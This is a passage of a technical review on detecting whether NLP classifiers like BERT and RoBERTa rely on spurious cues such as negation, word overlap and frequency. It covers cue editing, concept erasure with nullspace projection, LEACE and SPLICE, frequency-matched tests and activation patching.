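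4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. The cue counts as used if its removal lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

For example, "The hotel was full" contradicts "There were no guests at the hotel". Changing the second sentence to "The hotel stood empty" removes the negation word "no" but keeps the contradiction. If a model becomes much less confident that the pair is a contradiction, the negation word probably contributed to its original prediction.

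All ten MNLI rules passed the third stage for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The outcome was the same in three training runs. The table shows six of the ten rules and how many percentage points BERT's probability dropped for each.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Drop | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
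| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as *all* and *none* | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| *Always* or *every*, then *never* or *no* | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

About 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the rest, which gives the odds ratio of 2.86. The introduction to *UNMASK* gives this ratio for *never* alone, but the paper's tables show that the ratio is for a list of 21 words that includes *never*.

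The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one that the edits did not confirm for either model. This is weak evidence that the models ignore it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation words did, but the test had only 27 edited pairs and, by Ravuru and Srivastava's estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The three cues confirmed only for BERT also had fairly few pairs (47 to 78, compared with 93 to 421 for the six confirmed for both models), although their effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points.

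The drops may also overstate the effect of each cue. If a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so each drop is an upper limit on any single cue's effect. The edited pairs also came from examples where the cue's label was correct. A fine-tuned model usually gives the correct label a high probability, so almost any rewording could lower it. Edits of the same size that leave the cue in place would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone. However, a human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 accepted MNLI edits kept the correct label, and the failures were subtle, such as a change from *never* to *rarely*.

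The edits did not confirm any cues for sentiment. On two collections of film reviews, the statistical stage selected lists of words such as *terrible* and *excellent*, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 lists had enough examples to test, and removing the listed words changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. BERT may still use a word like *terrible*, because an edited review has to remain negative, so another negative phrase must replace the word, and BERT evidently recognises that phrase too. The result shows that rewording alone need not lower a model's confidence, which makes the MNLI drops more credible.

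If a model depends on these cues, training it not to use them should reduce its errors where they mislead. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a simple model on the cues alone and combined it with BERT during training, which pushed BERT to learn what the cues couldn't explain. Accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%. On a dataset of toxic comments, they used the rules to form balanced groups of examples and retrained only BERT's final layer. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups.

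### Erasing a property from the vectors

Some properties cannot be edited out of a text. Every word has a part of speech, for example. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead erase the property from a network's vectors and run the rest of the network on the altered vectors.

They use a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe to predict the property, takes the direction *w* that the probe relies on and removes the part of each vector *h* that lies in that direction:

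$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

It then trains a new probe on the altered vectors and removes another direction, repeating this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value. If the property has more than two values, each round removes several directions.

Elazar and colleagues erased linguistic properties from BERT's final vectors and tested how well it could still identify each word of a sentence. Its normal accuracy is 94%. Erasing broad part-of-speech categories lowered this to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Erasing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, although a probe could predict that information with 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085).

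But nullspace projection can remove far too much. To erase grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two newer methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average vector and the average of the rest. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each kind of erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

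| Erased property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so those drops don't show whether the model uses the property. Random removal did almost no damage with the newer methods, and erasing the property always did more. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations in this task, but erasing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, rather than the about 85 estimated with nullspace projection.

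### Erasure and correlated information

A deeper problem is that even precise erasure affects information that correlates with the erased property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) demonstrated this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained a RoBERTa model to recognise contradictions on MNLI pairs that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one, so negation could not help it with the task. Erasing negation should therefore have had no effect, but the model's accuracy eventually fell to chance when they fitted the erasure on data where negation and contradiction were correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on negation.

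The 1,000 candidate words from the first section show how this could happen with word frequency. They include 450 rare terms, 50 common terms, 50 rare non-terms and 450 common non-terms. Suppose each word's vector has one entry for term status (1 for terms, −1 for non-terms) and one for rarity (1 for rare words, −1 for common words), and the classifier reads only the term entry. The average term entry is 0.8 among rare words and −0.8 among common words. In this simple case, LEACE erases rarity by subtracting the average rare-word vector from each rare word's vector, and the average common-word vector from each common word's vector.

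| Kind of word | Term entry before | Term entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare term | 1 | 0.2 |
| Common term | 1 | 1.8 |
| Rare non-term | −1 | −1.8 |
| Common non-term | −1 | −0.2 |

The classifier ignored rarity before the erasure, but now it scores common terms much higher than rare ones. An analyst who saw its confidence in *tachycardia* fall sharply would wrongly conclude that it had relied on rarity. Any method that removes every linear trace of rarity has this problem on these words, because 90% of the terms are rare and correct term scores therefore correlate with rarity. Kumar and colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment with artificial text, where stopping the erasure early left a classifier more dependent on the cue than it was at the start.

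The analyst can avoid the problem by fitting the erasure on data where terms and non-terms each include equal numbers of rare and common words. The average term entry is then zero for both rare and common words, so the erasure leaves that entry unchanged. In Kumar and colleagues' MNLI experiment, the model also stayed above chance only when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for the erasure.

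Several newer methods try to protect correlated information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, which erases a property but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task's label. In the example, SPLICE would change the term entry to about 0.56 for rare terms and 5 for common ones. The average over all terms stays at 1, but the entry still depends on rarity. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) keeps the altered vectors close to those that natural texts produce and reports a better balance between removing a property and preserving the rest.

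Two properties are especially hard to separate when a network stores them in nearly the same direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that any linear edit that deletes one direction and preserves the other must magnify some vectors by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. When ρ is 0.99, this factor is about 7.

Editing a model's input text can give very different results from editing its vectors. Removing the listed sentiment words from film reviews had almost no effect on BERT. But when Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions for eight of the word lists from BERT's vectors, its accuracy on the reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, presumably because this removed much of the information about sentiment itself.

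### Why frequency is hard to change

An editor can vary word frequency in a sentence only by replacing a word with a more or less common one, which also changes the spelling and usually the length and meaning. UNMASK could not have proposed corpus frequency as a cue, because its rules use only standard Python operations on the text and cannot look up how common a word is elsewhere.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method for detecting texts that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. Attackers' substitutes tend to be rarer than the original words, so the method replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. A large drop could have causes other than reliance on frequency. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text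 Classification* (2021) reports that attackers' substitutes are often rare in the training data and also relatively more common under a different label. Replacing them therefore changes word–label association as well as frequency. The replacement may also change the text's meaning, since checks based on the similarity of word vectors miss some substitutes that are not real synonyms, according to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022).

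### Frequency-matched substitution

A better test replaces terms in the same sentences in two ways. The first changes frequency by replacing a term with a rarer or more common term of similar meaning, such as *clot* with *thrombus* or *fainting* with *syncope*. The second changes term status by replacing a term with an equally frequent word that is not a term. The words should also match in part of speech, length and number of subword pieces, and none should occur in the fine-tuning data.

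Suppose the test gives these average probabilities for the label "term":

| | Rare | Common | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Not a term | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.45 | |

The frequency effect is the average of the two differences between rare and common words, (0.35 + 0.40)/2 = 0.375. The effect of being a term is (0.40 + 0.45)/2 = 0.425. If the matching has removed the other differences between the words, this model responds to both word frequency and whether the word is a term. A rare non-term (0.50) scores almost as high as a common term (0.55) because rarity raises its score.

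An unmatched comparison would exaggerate the effect of frequency. In the 1,000-word dataset, 90% of the rare words are terms, so the average probability for rare words would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. The average for common words would be 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.145. The difference, 0.715, is almost twice the matched effect because it also includes much of the effect of being a term.

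The test's precision depends on the number of different words. With 50 words in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, each effect would have a standard error of about 0.035.

### Invented words and altered counts

Even good synonyms differ in their history and connotations. Invented words avoid this problem, and they all have a corpus frequency of zero because none of them occurs in the pretraining text. An experimenter can put the same invented word in one sentence that presents it as a disease and in another that presents it as a nickname. If the model marks the word as a term only in the first sentence, its decision must depend on the context. Spelling can still matter, because a word like *dorvitis* looks like a disease in any sentence. Each word should therefore appear in both kinds of sentence.

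This test can't measure the effect of frequency, because the frequency never varies. To vary it, the experimenter has to change the pretraining text, as Wei and colleagues did with real verbs. The experimenter could, for example, replace a random 1% of the occurrences of *heart* with an invented word before pretraining. The two words would then have the same meaning and appear in similar contexts, but *heart* would be 99 times as common. If the network was then fine-tuned on data that contained neither word, and gave the invented word a higher probability of being a term than *heart*, the difference in frequency would be the likely cause. The experimenter would need several invented words to rule out an effect of spelling.

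The invented word would still have to occur often enough for the network to learn its meaning. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, BERT needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb form to identify it as singular or plural. Pretraining a new network for each set of counts also takes a lot of compute. Continuing to pretrain an existing network on altered text would take less.

Changing the fine-tuning data is even easier, but it tests where the frequency effect comes from. An experimenter could select examples so that rare words are no more likely than common ones to be terms. If the effect disappeared, the network had probably learned it from the original labels. If it remained, it probably came from pretraining.

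In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared how five pretrained Pythia models process rare and common words internally. They used a copying task in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and, for each band, searched for a small set of internal connections that was sufficient for the task.

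The sets of connections selected for each frequency band looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections selected for one band generally worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the performance. Internal vectors were also interchangeable between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Their test could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and it did not cover individual features inside each component. Copying also requires no judgement about the word, so a fine-tuned classifier could still use frequency to decide what is a term.

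### When frequency has no effect

A matched test that finds no frequency effect may be too weak to detect one. Algayres and colleagues used enough sentence pairs to keep the standard error below 0.02 at every frequency level, which is a useful target. It also helps to check that the change in frequency affected the model at all, as White and Arase did by measuring the probabilities of their sentences.

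An average can also hide two opposite effects. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a word is a term, and gives 0.90 for rare terms, 0.70 for common terms, 0.10 for rare non-terms and 0.30 for common non-terms. Rarity raises the probability by 0.20 for terms and lowers it by 0.20 for non-terms, so the two changes average to zero. The model still responds to frequency, because it is more confident about rare words, but it doesn't treat them all as terms.

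Even a precise null result would not prove that the model has learned what a term is. A model that marks every word ending in *-ia* would show no frequency effect for *tachycardia* and the much more common *pneumonia*, because it would mark both, but it would also wrongly mark *nostalgia*. A model could use capital letters, word length, word–label associations or nearby words as similar shortcuts.

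Few people would think to check for some of the cues that may remain. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything from reviews except stop words, such as *and*, *of* and *the*, and shuffled those. BERT models trained on the shuffled stop words still told positive from negative reviews with 77% accuracy on Yelp and 69% on the film site IMDB, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching the frequencies of the sentiment words would not have removed this cue.

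However, a model trained on complete reviews may make little use of this cue. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews, it scored 94.2% on complete reviews but only 57.7% on shuffled stop words. Its predictions on tweets were mildly biased towards the stop-word patterns of the IMDB reviews, and those of a network without pretraining were more strongly biased.

### Positive evidence for a linguistic rule

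To show that a model has learned a linguistic property, researchers need cases where that property predicts a different answer from every plausible surface cue. One good test uses the same word in different contexts, such as *bubble* in a sentence about house prices and in one about a tyre. This keeps the word's spelling, length, frequency and past labels constant. A model could still get the answer from nearby words such as *market*, so the test should include sentences where those words suggest the wrong answer, such as one about a child blowing a bubble at a market.

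Wei and colleagues tested BERT on subject-verb pairs that had never appeared together in its pretraining text. In nonsense sentences, it chose the wrong verb form for 17.6% of these new pairs, compared with 15.6% of pairs it had encountered. A model that had only memorised pairs would have been wrong half the time on the new ones. BERT must therefore have learned something general about agreement, even though the same study showed that verb frequency strongly affects its errors. So whether frequency affects a model's predictions doesn't settle whether the model has learned a linguistic rule.

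Interventions inside the network can add further support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, distinguishes erasure, which tests the effect of removing information, from activation patching, which tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Activation patching copies internal vectors from one input into the processing of another. An analyst could copy the vector for *bubble* from the sentence about house prices into the sentence about the tyre. If the network then marked *bubble* as a term, the copied vector must contain enough information for that decision. This information could not be corpus frequency, since the word is the same in both sentences. It could still be the general topic of house prices, so the analyst would also need pairs of sentences on the same topic, where *bubble* is a term in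 only one.
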